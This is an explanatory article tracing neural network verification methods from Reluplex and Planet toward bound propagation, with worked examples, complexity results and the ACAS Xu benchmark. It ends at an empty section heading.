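# From Reluplex to bound propagation: how neural network verification changed its methods, 2017 to 2020

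## What does it mean to verify a neural network, and why is it hard?

Neural network verification means proving, by computer, that a trained network gives an acceptable output for every input in a stated set. Testing can expose mistakes but cannot prove there are none, because it checks only chosen inputs and leaves infinitely many others unexamined. This matters most where a network helps steer a machine such as an aircraft, or where someone may tamper with the network's inputs. Researchers have known since 2013 that a tiny change to an image can make a classifier mislabel it.

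The first tools to handle networks of a useful size, in 2017, split the problem into cases and checked each with a general technique for linear arithmetic. By 2020, the fastest tools used closed-form formulas to push linear bounds through the network layer by layer. This method, called bound propagation, takes much less computation but does not always give a definite answer. It still shapes the field. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner of this contest, which researchers have held every year since 2020, was α,β-CROWN, a tool that combines bound propagation with a search over cases. Even so, the paper describes verification as "an open problem".

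### The problem, stated exactly

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers in which the output of each layer is the input of the next. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a matrix of weights A, a vector of biases b and an activation function f, which together turn an input vector x into f(Ax + b). In a ReLU network, the activation function is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), though some layers, usually the last, apply no activation. A ReLU is active when it receives a positive number, which it passes on unchanged, and inactive when it receives a negative number, in which case it outputs zero.

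A property consists of a region of allowed inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet throughout that region. In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) call the region C and the condition P, and ask for a proof that P holds for the network's output f(x) whenever x lies in C. The condition is a linear inequality, or several joined by "and" and "or". A typical condition is that output 1 is at least as large as output 2.

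What to prove about an image classifier is less obvious. As Bollig points out, nobody can write down a formula for which pictures show a dog, and with such a formula the network would be unnecessary. But one can require that small changes to a picture not change the answer, a property called local robustness. Most papers of this period measure the change with the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single coordinate, so within distance ε every pixel may move up or down by at most ε, independently of the others. The region C is then a box around one chosen image, and P requires the score of the original label to stay at least as high as every other score. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) also defines the smallest ε at which robustness fails, which later papers call the minimum adversarial distortion. A proof of local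 robustness covers only the box around one image and does not show that the network is robust around any other image.

Verifiers usually look for a counterexample, which is an allowed input whose output breaks the condition. If none exists, the property holds. Bunel and colleagues turn this search into a minimization. For a condition such as cᵀy ≥ b, they add a final layer that computes cᵀy − b and look for the smallest value it can take. A positive minimum proves the property and gives the margin by which it holds. If the minimum is negative, the input that produces it is a counterexample.

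A sound verifier never declares a false property proved. A complete verifier, given enough time, always either proves the property or produces a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown", even when the property is true. Nobody in the field wants to give up soundness, and the scoring of the 2026 contest reflects this. A correct result earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and an incorrect result loses 150. Urban and Miné (2021) report in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that complete methods take several hours for networks of hundreds or thousands of neurons. They add that the guarantees typically apply to exact real arithmetic, not the rounded arithmetic that computers use to run networks.

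### A network small enough to check by hand

Bunel and colleagues illustrate the methods on a network with two inputs, one hidden layer of two ReLUs and one output. It serves as the running example from here on:

- x1 and x2 each lie between −2 and 2
- a = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- b = ReLU(−x1 − x2)
- y = −a − b
- to prove: y > −5 for all allowed inputs

The property is true. The two ReLUs receive the same number with opposite signs, so at most one of them has a positive output, and a + b is the absolute value of x1 + x2. Hence y = −|x1 + x2|. On the allowed square, x1 + x2 runs from −4 to 4, so the smallest value of y is −4, at the corners (2, 2) and (−2, −2), which leaves a margin of 1.

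A program cannot count on spotting such a pattern in a network with thousands of weights. The cheapest mechanical substitute is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number in the network by a range that is sure to contain it. For a weighted sum with weights w_k, bias β and inputs between l_k and u_k, the rule is:

lower bound = β + Σ (w_k⁺ · l_k + w_k⁻ · u_k)

upper bound = β + Σ (w_k⁺ · u_k + w_k⁻ · l_k)

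where w⁺ = max(w, 0) and w⁻ = min(w, 0). In words, the lower bound pairs each positive weight with its input's smallest value and each negative weight with its input's largest. To pass a ReLU, one applies the ReLU to both ends of the range. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the example, both ReLUs receive a value in [−4, 4], so a and b both lie in [0, 4], and the output y = −a − b lies in [−8, 0]. The bound −8 is valid but too weak to show that y > −5, so interval arithmetic returns "unknown" even though the property is true. The output could equal −8 only if a and b were both 4, which is impossible because a = 4 needs x1 + x2 = 4, while b = 4 needs x1 + x2 = −4. Interval arithmetic misses this because it keeps the ranges of a and b but not the fact that both depend on the same inputs. Much of the work from 2017 to 2020 developed ways to keep more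 of that information without too much extra computation.

### Why the number of cases explodes

The ranges of the values entering the ReLUs, [−4, 4] for both neurons here, are called pre-activation bounds, and they determine how hard a network is to verify. If a neuron's lower bound is at least zero, its ReLU returns its input unchanged and can be removed. If the upper bound is at most zero, the output is always zero. In both cases the neuron is called stable, and it behaves as a linear function on this input region. A neuron with a negative lower bound and a positive upper bound is unstable, because its range includes the ReLU's kink at zero.

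Once every unstable neuron is fixed as active or inactive, the whole network is linear. Finding the smallest output is then a linear program, which has a linear objective and linear constraints, and standard solvers handle it quickly. The running example has two unstable neurons, so there are four cases.

| a | b | Inputs that fit the case | y | Smallest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | −(x1 + x2) | −4 |
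| inactive | active | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | −4 |
| active | active | x1 + x2 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | x1 + x2 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

No case goes below −4, so the property holds. This method is sound and complete, and it is easy for two neurons, but n unstable neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied aircraft networks with 300 ReLUs each; if all 300 were unstable, there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. A clever search can reduce the work by discarding some combinations early, such as the two rows of the table that shrink to a line because the state of one neuron nearly decides the state of the other. But Katz and colleagues observed exponential growth in practice with a general-purpose solver that lists the cases.

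### Is there a shortcut?

There is probably no fast algorithm that can verify every neural network. In an appendix to the Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues argue that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear constraints on inputs and outputs is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but all known algorithms for finding them take exponential time in the worst case. A fast algorithm for one of these problems would give a fast algorithm for all of them.

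The argument translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses at once. Suppose for the moment that the network's inputs can only be 0 (false) or 1 (true). Small pieces of network, which the paper calls gadgets, then imitate logic:

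- "Not x" is 1 − x.
- "q1 or q2 or q3" is 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3). This gives 0 if all three are 0 and exactly 1 otherwise, because the ReLU cuts off any surplus when two or three of them are true.
- "All n clauses hold" becomes the demand that the n clause outputs add up to n.

The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes the final sum equal n. Anyone with a fast, complete verifier could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

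The published proof makes an error in handling real inputs, which are not restricted to 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues let each input range over [0, 1] and add a gadget, max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), whose output they require to lie in [0, ε]. They claim that only inputs near 0 or 1 pass, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, show that every input in [0, 1] does. For example, x = 2ε gives 0 when ε is small. Their replacement is ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which equals zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Its two opposed ReLUs add up to an absolute value, as in the running example.

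Sälzer and Lange also repair the other half of the proof, that solutions are easy to check. Katz and colleagues proposed to guess an input and run the network on it, but they didn't show that some suitable input can be written down in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the state of each ReLU and solve the rest as a linear program. The theorem still holds, and the repair shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLUs, since the problem takes only polynomial time if their number stays below a fixed limit. Stable neurons are already linear, so a verifier's difficulty comes from the unstable ones.

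Later results show that verification remains hard under several restrictions on the network. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and one output, and also when the weights and biases take just three values (zero, one positive number and one negative number). Limiting the number of inputs does not remove the difficulty either. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can verify even shallow networks in time bounded by a fixed polynomial in the network's size multiplied by a factor that depends only on the number of inputs.

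These theorems concern the worst case, so they do not show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. Katz and colleagues designed their solver expecting that many ReLUs would be irrelevant to a given property. But unless all NP-complete problems can be solved quickly, no method can be sound, complete and fast on every network and property.

### What researchers could verify before 2017

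Bunel and colleagues trace the subject back to a 2001 paper by Radosław Zakrzewski on simple networks with one hidden layer, while Urban and Miné credit the first formal method to Pulina and Tacchella's *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010). Pulina and Tacchella trained a network with three hidden neurons to predict the position of an industrial robot's hand along one axis from six joint angles. Its neurons used a smooth S-shaped activation instead of the ReLU, so they covered the curve with boxes and gave the resulting constraints to a solver. If this coarse version was safe, the network was safe too. If the solver returned a counterexample that the real network did not reproduce, they narrowed the boxes and tried again.

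They proved in this way that the prediction never left the range ±0.575 metres, and found inputs that took it outside ±0.55. The training data had stayed within ±0.35. Greater precision made the checks much slower. With three neurons, one easy check took 0.13 seconds at p = 0.5, about 30 seconds at p = 0.05, and some 27 hours at p = 0.005. *Checking Safety of Neural Networks with SMT Solvers* (Tacchella, 2011) compared several solvers and found such problems hard for the best programs of the day. Katz and colleagues surveyed the existing tools in 2017 and found that they could handle at most a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes.

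Bastani and colleagues analyzed far larger networks in 2016, including a 23-layer image classifier, by giving up on proving robustness. They fixed every ReLU in its state at the original image and searched for the nearest misclassified input only in the region where those states persist. The network is linear in that region, so the search needs only one linear program. In the running example, a search starting from the point (1, 1) would cover only the half of the square where x1 + x2 ≥ 0. Any adversarial input it finds is genuine, but a closer one may lie elsewhere, so the reported distance can only overstate the network's robustness and cannot certify it. The method still measured robustness better than earlier attacks did.

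The main tools of the following four years were:

- 2017: Reluplex and Planet, which search over the states of the ReLUs with solvers built for the purpose
- 2017: MIPVerify, which hands the problem to a commercial mixed-integer programming solver
- 2017: the linear programming bound of Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, designed for training as well as for checking
- 2017: BaB, the branch-and-bound verifier of Bunel and colleagues
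- 2018: AI2 and ReluVal, which refine the idea of interval arithmetic
- 2018: Fast-Lin and CROWN, which propagate linear bounds
- 2019: DeepPoly, which arrives at similar bounds from program analysis
- 2019: Marabou, the successor to Reluplex
- 2020: auto_LiRPA, which extends linear bound propagation to general network architectures

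## How did Reluplex and Planet reach exact answers?

Reluplex and Planet, both from 2017, are sound and complete verifiers for ReLU networks. They are designed to avoid checking every combination of active and inactive ReLUs one at a time. Reluplex delays fixing each ReLU as active or inactive for as long as possible, and many ReLUs never need to be fixed. Planet fixes ReLUs early and tests those choices against a linear approximation of the whole network, which can rule out many combinations at once.

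### How an SMT solver divides the work

Both tools adapt the design of an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic can be true. (The letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories".) In the running example, a counterexample is a set of numbers that meets all of the following conditions, where a_in and b_in are the values entering the two ReLUs:

- x1 and x2 lie between −2 and 2
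- a_in = x1 + x2 and b_in = −x1 − x2
- y = −a − b
- y ≤ −5
- either a_in ≥ 0 and a = a_in, or a_in ≤ 0 and a = 0
- either b_in ≥ 0 and b = b_in, or b_in ≤ 0 and b = 0

Only the two conditions with an "or" go beyond linear arithmetic, so an SMT solver splits the work between two programs. A SAT solver, which works only with true and false, picks one side of each "or". An arithmetic solver then looks for numbers that satisfy both these choices and the linear conditions. If such numbers exist, the search ends. If not, the SAT solver records a rule, called a conflict clause, that forbids that combination of choices, and tries another combination.

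SAT solvers are fast partly because they avoid guessing values they can deduce. When a clause such as "p or q or r" has only one option left, because p and q are already false, the solver immediately sets r to true, a step called unit propagation. Conflict clauses, which the solver adds after reaching a contradiction in one part of the search, can lead to more unit propagation in other parts.

This division of labour works badly for neural networks. The SAT solver receives labels such as "a is active" but no information about how the neurons influence one another, so it may pass every combination to the arithmetic solver in turn. Katz and colleagues instead built the ReLU into the arithmetic solver by extending the simplex method, the standard procedure for linear constraints. They used the Boolean search only when the arithmetic solver stopped making progress.

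### What simplex does

Simplex looks for numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and bounds. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) works through this small case:

- s1 = x + y, and s1 must be at least 0
- s2 = −2x + y, and s2 must be at least 2
- s3 = −10x + y, and s3 must be at least −5

The list of equations is called the tableau. A variable that stands alone on the left of an equation is basic, and the variables on the right are non-basic. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable. It can change the value of a non-basic variable directly, which is called an update, and it then recomputes the basic variables from the equations. The equations therefore always hold, and the values can violate only the bounds.

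All values start at 0. The bound on s2 fails, because s2 is 0 and should be at least 2. Simplex can't change s2 directly, so it lowers x to −1, which raises s2 to 2. It then performs a pivot, which swaps the roles of x and s2: it solves the second equation for x and substitutes the result into the others. The tableau becomes:

- x = 0.5y − 0.5s2
- s1 = 1.5y − 0.5s2
- s3 = −4y + 5s2

Now s2 is non-basic, so it stays at 2 while simplex corrects another variable. Lowering x has reduced s1 to −1, below its bound of 0. Raising y by 2/3 brings s1 back to 0. This gives x = −2/3, y = 2/3 and s3 = 22/3. All bounds now hold, so simplex stops.

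Pivots also show when no solution exists, by producing an equation that contradicts the bounds. Suppose the conditions are s1 = x + y ≥ 0, s2 = −x − 2y ≥ 2 and s3 = −x + y ≥ 1. After two pivots, one of the equations is s3 = −3s1 − 2s2. Since s1 is at least 0 and s2 is at least 2, s3 is at most −4, so it cannot satisfy s3 ≥ 1.

### How Reluplex repairs ReLUs

The name Reluplex is short for "ReLU with simplex". Simplex already lets variables break their bounds for a time, and Reluplex extends the same tolerance to ReLUs. It represents each ReLU by a pair of variables, one for the value entering and one for the value leaving. At first the two need not match, although the outgoing variable may not be negative. The program then works as follows:

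1. Run simplex until every variable lies within its bounds. If that is impossible, no counterexample exists, since adding the ReLU conditions could only make the problem harder.
2. Look for a pair whose outgoing value is not the ReLU of its incoming value. If every pair matches, the current values are a genuine counterexample.
3. Repair one mismatched pair, either by setting the outgoing value to the ReLU of the incoming one or by setting the incoming value equal to the outgoing one. If the variable to be changed is basic, pivot first.
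4. Return to step 1, because the repair may have pushed other variables out of bounds.
5. If one pair has needed five repairs, split the problem into a case where that ReLU is active and a case where it is inactive, and solve each separately.

Without the last step, simplex and the repairs could keep undoing each other's changes forever. Katz and colleagues chose the threshold of five by experiment. It limits splitting to the ReLUs that repeated repairs fail to fix.

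The Reluplex paper illustrates the method on a network with one input x, two hidden neurons h = ReLU(x) and k = ReLU(−x), and an output z = h + k. The question is whether some input between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. The answer is yes, since z equals x on that range, but Reluplex has to find that answer. The values entering the two ReLUs are h_in and k_in, and the equations also require h_in = x and k_in = −x.

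| Step | x | h_in | h | k_in | k | z | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | z is below 0.5 |
| Raise z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | z differs from h + k |
| Raise h | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | h differs from ReLU(h_in) |
| Raise h_in | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | h_in differs from x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | k_in differs from −x |
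| Lower k_in | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

Inside the program, each equation has an extra variable that absorbs the temporary differences, and simplex then drives that variable back to zero. Only one of the five changes, raising h_in, is a ReLU repair. The other four are ordinary simplex steps. Reluplex found the answer, x = 0.5, without having to decide whether either ReLU is active.

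### When a split is needed

The running example is harder because there is no counterexample to find. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) traces the first steps Reluplex takes on it. All values start at 0, which breaks the condition y ≤ −5. Simplex sets a = 1 and b = 4, which is allowed because a and b so far need only lie between 0 and 4. But b_in is still 0, so Reluplex makes b_in match b by raising it to 4. Simplex then restores the equations by moving x1 and x2 to −2, which makes a_in = −4.

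The published trace ends there with one mismatch left, because a is 1 but ReLU(−4) is 0. The next steps can be worked out by hand. If Reluplex repairs the pair by setting a to 0, y rises to −4 and breaks y ≤ −5 again. Since b is already at its maximum of 4, simplex has to push a back up to 1. The same repair repeats until the count reaches five and Reluplex splits on a.

- If a is inactive, then a = 0 and y = −b. Since b is at most 4, y cannot fall below −4.
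- If a is active, then a_in ≥ 0. Since b_in = −a_in, the value entering b is at most 0, so b = 0 and y = −a, which again cannot fall below −4.

Both cases contradict y ≤ −5, so the property holds. One split was enough, and Reluplex never had to split on b.

In the active case, Reluplex needs to derive that b_in is at most 0. It does this by bound tightening, which applies the rule of interval arithmetic to the equations in the tableau. The rule gives only b_in ≤ 4 from the original equation b_in = −x1 − x2. But after a pivot swaps a_in with x1, the equation becomes b_in = −a_in, and the new bound a_in ≥ 0 gives b_in ≤ 0. The tableau thus preserves the link between the two neurons, which plain interval arithmetic loses.

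Katz and colleagues' program does a little bound tightening after each pivot, and every few thousand pivots it tightens bounds using all the equations. This takes time, and other simplex programs do it sparingly, but here it was worthwhile. They often found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tightened bounds made it unnecessary to split on the rest. For the aircraft networks, which have 300 ReLUs, that means about 30 splits in a row, which can still produce a billion cases.

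Tightening can also expose a contradiction, when a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound. The simplest response is to undo the latest split and try its other half, but that won't help if an earlier split caused the contradiction. Katz and colleagues give the example of a search that is eight splits deep when it finds a contradiction caused by split five. Changing splits six, seven and eight would only lead to the same contradiction, so Reluplex undoes all three at once and returns to split five. SAT solvers had used this technique, known as conflict analysis, since the 1990s.

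If the value entering a ReLU has a lower bound just below zero, such as −0.001, Reluplex can also round the bound up to 0 and treat the neuron as active. Any counterexample it then finds is genuine, because this only narrows the search. If it finds none, it must go back and examine the part it left out, so the shortcut helps only when a counterexample exists.

Reluplex is sound because none of its steps can rule out a real counterexample. Pivots only rewrite the equations, so the counterexample still satisfies them. Tightened bounds follow from the equations and the older bounds, so they cannot exclude it. When Reluplex splits on a ReLU, the counterexample falls into one of the two halves. Some part of the search therefore always contains it, and that part cannot end in a contradiction. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes the search as a tree and makes the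 equivalent point that if simplex finds a contradiction at every leaf, the original question has no solution. Reluplex is also complete, because in the worst case it splits on every ReLU and leaves only ordinary simplex problems, which always terminate. These arguments assume exact arithmetic, but the program rounds its numbers to save time.

### Reluplex against general solvers

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers (CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSat) and with Gurobi, a commercial program for linear and mixed-integer optimization. They used two of their aircraft networks, chosen arbitrarily, and eight simple properties. For each property, every solver had four hours to determine whether a certain output could reach a given value. The value was reachable in all eight cases.

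| Solver | Properties solved, out of 8 | Time for each one solved |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
| CVC4 | 0 | none |
| Z3 | 0 | none |

Reluplex needed less than ten seconds for seven of the eight. Gurobi was faster on the three it solved. According to its logs, it answered almost at once when it could avoid splitting into cases, and ran out of time whenever it had to split. This supports the idea behind Reluplex, that avoiding splits saves time.

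The comparison is still narrow. All eight properties were satisfiable, so the solvers only had to find an input that satisfied each one, which a method based on repairs should be good at. They never had to prove that no such input exists, which is the harder part of verification. Katz and colleagues also proved properties of the aircraft networks with Reluplex, but did not run the other solvers on those. The SMT solvers also computed with exact fractions, which Katz and colleagues say is ten or more times slower than the rounded arithmetic in Reluplex.

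Gurobi had a different disadvantage, because Katz and colleagues described each ReLU to it using one very large constant instead of the neuron's actual bounds. Until Gurobi splits on such a ReLU, it has almost no upper limit on the ReLU's output, and so almost nothing to rule cases out with. The Planet experiment suggests that this mattered a great deal.

### The triangle relaxation

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) constrains a ReLU's output before deciding whether the ReLU is active. This method, which later papers call the triangle relaxation, is the part of Planet that remained in use.

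Take an unstable ReLU with input x, output y and pre-activation bounds l < 0 < u. Its graph runs flat from the point (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then climbs along the diagonal to (u, u). A linear program can only work with convex regions, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. Any convex region that contains the graph must therefore contain the whole triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The triangle is itself convex, so it is the smallest region that will do. Its three sides give three linear conditions:

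- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

The last condition describes the triangle's upper side, a line that rises from 0 at x = l to u at x = u. The triangle is a relaxation because it contains every point the ReLU can produce, along with some it can't. So if the relaxed problem has no counterexample, the real network has none either.

Reluplex also relaxes its ReLUs, in the sense that simplex works with each ReLU's input x and output y before they satisfy y = max(0, x). Bunel and colleagues write the relaxed conditions as y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u, where u is the upper bound on x. Planet uses the same first two conditions, but its upper limit on y falls as x decreases, while Reluplex's stays at u. For a neuron with bounds −4 and 4, Planet's triangle has an area of 8 and Reluplex's region has an area of 24.

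The running example shows what the extra area costs. Under the looser conditions, a and b may both equal 4 whatever the inputs are, so y can be as low as −8. That is no better than interval arithmetic, and it is why Reluplex has to split. The triangle gives these upper limits instead:

a ≤ 4(a_in + 4)/8 = (a_in + 4)/2

b ≤ 4(b_in + 4)/8 = (b_in + 4)/2

Since b_in = −a_in, adding the limits cancels the two inputs and leaves a + b ≤ 4. This gives y ≥ −4, which is the exact minimum, so the property follows without any splits. Bunel and colleagues also report that Planet finishes this example before its search begins, but they print the improved lower bound on y as −3, which cannot be right because the network outputs −4 at (2, 2).

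The relaxed minimum matches the true one here partly by luck. When x1 + x2 = 0, the triangles still allow a = b = 2 and therefore y = −4, although the network's real output is 0. This error doesn't change the minimum, because the network does reach −4 at another input. In a network with several layers, the errors of one layer feed into the next, and the relaxed minimum can be far below the true one. The triangle is the smallest convex region for a single ReLU, but it doesn't account for how several ReLUs behave together.

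### How Planet searches

Planet first computes bounds for every neuron with interval arithmetic. It uses them to build a linear program that describes the whole network, with a triangle in place of each unstable ReLU. It then tightens the bounds by solving the linear program for the smallest and largest value of each neuron. Tighter bounds make the triangles narrower, which allows the bounds to be tightened again, so Ehlers repeats the process until they hardly change. The linear program also includes the condition that a counterexample would have to meet, such as y ≤ −5, so the bounds need to hold only for possible counterexamples and can be tighter still.

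If this does not give an answer, a SAT solver starts choosing phases, Ehlers's word for the active and inactive states of a neuron. Before each new choice, Planet adds the phases chosen so far to the linear program and checks whether any solution remains. If none does, the search can discard every way of completing those choices. If a solution remains once every neuron has a phase, it is a real counterexample, because no ReLU is still relaxed.

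When the linear program has no solution, Planet gives the SAT solver a conflict clause, which rules out the combination of phases that caused the failure. Suppose the solver has fixed the phases of 40 neurons. A clause that forbids all 40 together removes only about one combination in a trillion. If just two of those phases are incompatible, a clause naming only those two removes a quarter of all combinations. Planet looks for such short clauses with a procedure called elastic filtering. It allows every chosen phase to be violated and uses the linear program to minimize the total violation. It then makes the most violated phase strict again and repeats until the strict phases alone are impossible to satisfy. The clause contains only those strict phases.

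Verifiers still learn clauses this way. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, produces a proof when it finds part of the search space empty, and *PICID* (2025) extracts from each proof the few choices that made that part empty. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses the clauses from one verification problem on later, related ones.

Planet also gets information from the linear program when the program has a solution. It minimizes the sum of the undecided ReLUs' outputs, which tends to push each output down to its correct value. Where that happens, the corresponding phases are compatible with Planet's choices and need no further check for now. If the minimum sum is above zero, at least one undecided ReLU must be active, since otherwise all of those outputs could be zero. Planet adds this constraint to the SAT solver as a new clause.

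Solving linear programs is slow, so Planet uses a faster test between solves. Each time the SAT solver fixes a phase, Planet propagates the neurons' bounds through the network again to check whether that choice forces others. Ehlers gives an example with max pooling, an operation common in image networks that outputs the largest of its inputs. Suppose a max-pooling neuron receives one ReLU output between 0 and 1.5 and another between 0.1 and 2. If the SAT solver makes the first ReLU inactive, its output is 0, so the max-pooling neuron must pass on the second, which is at least 0.1. This reasoning serves the same purpose as unit propagation in an ordinary SAT solver and takes time proportional to the size of the network.

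Planet supports max pooling, an advance over Reluplex, which handled only ReLUs. But it lacks repairs like those that can lead Reluplex to a counterexample early. Bunel and colleagues point out that Planet reports a counterexample only after it has fixed the phase of every neuron, and that it has no special rule for choosing which neuron to split on next.

### The collision-detection benchmark

To test Planet, Ehlers trained a small network to predict whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. Its six inputs give the vehicles' relative position in two dimensions, the speed and direction of the second vehicle, and how fast each vehicle is turning. The network has 40 linear neurons, a max-pooling layer, a layer of 19 ReLUs and two ReLU outputs. Ehlers generated 3,000 training examples by simulation and left out near misses, in which only the safety margins around the vehicles overlap.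 In 86 of 100 attempts, training produced a network that classified every example correctly.

The verification task was to find, for each of 100 examples, how far all six inputs can vary before the prediction changes. Ehlers searched for this distance by repeatedly halving the range from 0 to 0.05, until the answer was accurate to 0.002. Each step checked whether the prediction is constant within a certain distance, so the search yielded 500 separate problems. Many of them are hard because repeated halving tests distances increasingly close to the one at which the prediction first changes.

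Planet, Yices and Gurobi each had up to an hour per problem. Ehlers judged Yices and Gurobi too slow for practical use when they worked from a plain description of the network. Both became much faster when he gave them the linear constraints from Planet's first stage, including the triangles, even after he added the time needed to compute those constraints. Yices was still slower than Planet, but Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet on most problems.

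Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the relaxation, not from Planet's own search. With the same constraints, a general-purpose commercial solver did at least as well as a search designed for neural networks. Ehlers attributed this to Gurobi's highly tuned code, since Planet spent most of its time solving linear programs with GLPK, a slower open-source package. That explanation is reasonable, but anyone who had a good commercial solver still had little need for Planet's search. As in the Reluplex comparison, Yices had the extra work of exact arithmetic.

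The benchmark's network had so few ReLUs that it soon stopped separating good verifiers from mediocre ones, though it remained useful for exposing wrong answers. When Bunel and colleagues reran all 500 problems with a wider set of tools, most of the tools, including Planet and Reluplex, solved every problem within about ten seconds. To run Reluplex, they had to express max pooling through ReLUs, using the identity max(p, q) = ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q − l) + l, where l is a lower bound on q.

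Larger networks were harder for Planet because it solves two linear programs per neuron before its search begins. On a standard network for recognizing handwritten digits, one of these linear programs took more than 30 minutes, so Ehlers had to simplify the network.

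## What did the ACAS Xu benchmark show, and which tools overtook Reluplex on it?

The main test of Reluplex was ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of its neural networks, which took more than ten days of computing and left five cases undecided. Wang, Pei and colleagues presented ReluVal in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018). ReluVal uses no solver and took about two days for nearly the same set. The team's next tool, Neurify, presented in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), took about five hours.

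### From a lookup table to 45 networks

The developers of ACAS Xu first stored the system's advice for each situation in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, a size that is a concern on an aircraft's certified computers. They then trained neural networks that reproduce the table in less than 3 MB.

Seven quantities describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder. Two of them determine which of 45 networks is used. These are the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, for which the developers chose nine values between 0 and 100 seconds. The other five are the inputs to the network: the distance and direction to the intruder, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft.

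Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, 300 in all, and five outputs that score the possible advisories: "clear of conflict" (the aircraft can stay on course), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

Earlier work on certifying such systems relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues point out that these simulations can't rule out faulty behaviour in a network, because its inputs vary continuously.

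### The ten properties and Reluplex's results

| | Property | Result | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score of "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | proved for 41 networks, timeout on 4 | 394,517 for the 41 |
| 2 | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 463 and 82,419 |
| 3 | If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is not "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 | 28,156 |
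| 4 | The same if the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly | proved for 42 | 12,475 |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | proved for 1 | 19,355 |
| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | proved for 1 | 180,288 |
| 7 | If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | timeout on 1 | – |
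| 8 | If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | false for 1 | 40,102 |
| 9 | A nearby intruder leads to "strong left" even if the last advice was "weak right" | proved for 1 | 99,634 |
| 10 | For a distant intruder, the advice is "clear of conflict" | proved for 1 | 19,944 |

Each property also sets exact ranges for the inputs. For property 1, the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. Both angles can take any value. Property 4 covers a much smaller region, with the intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and almost exactly ahead. Reluplex took about 2 hours 40 minutes per network to prove property 1, and five minutes per network for property 4.

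The size of the region probably explains much of this difference. Property 7, which timed out, allows the full range of every input, and Katz and colleagues attribute the timeout partly to that. They also tested local robustness around five points on one of the networks. At one point, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 alters the advice, and just over four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1.

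The two false properties were 2 and 8. The developers judged the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 was a real defect, an input for which the network's output did not match the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of this mismatch, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

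Each of the ten properties constrains the advice given in a single situation, and none states that the aircraft will not collide. A proof that following the advice keeps two aircraft apart would also need a model of how they move. Katz and colleagues leave that proof for later work.

### Why other researchers adopted the benchmark

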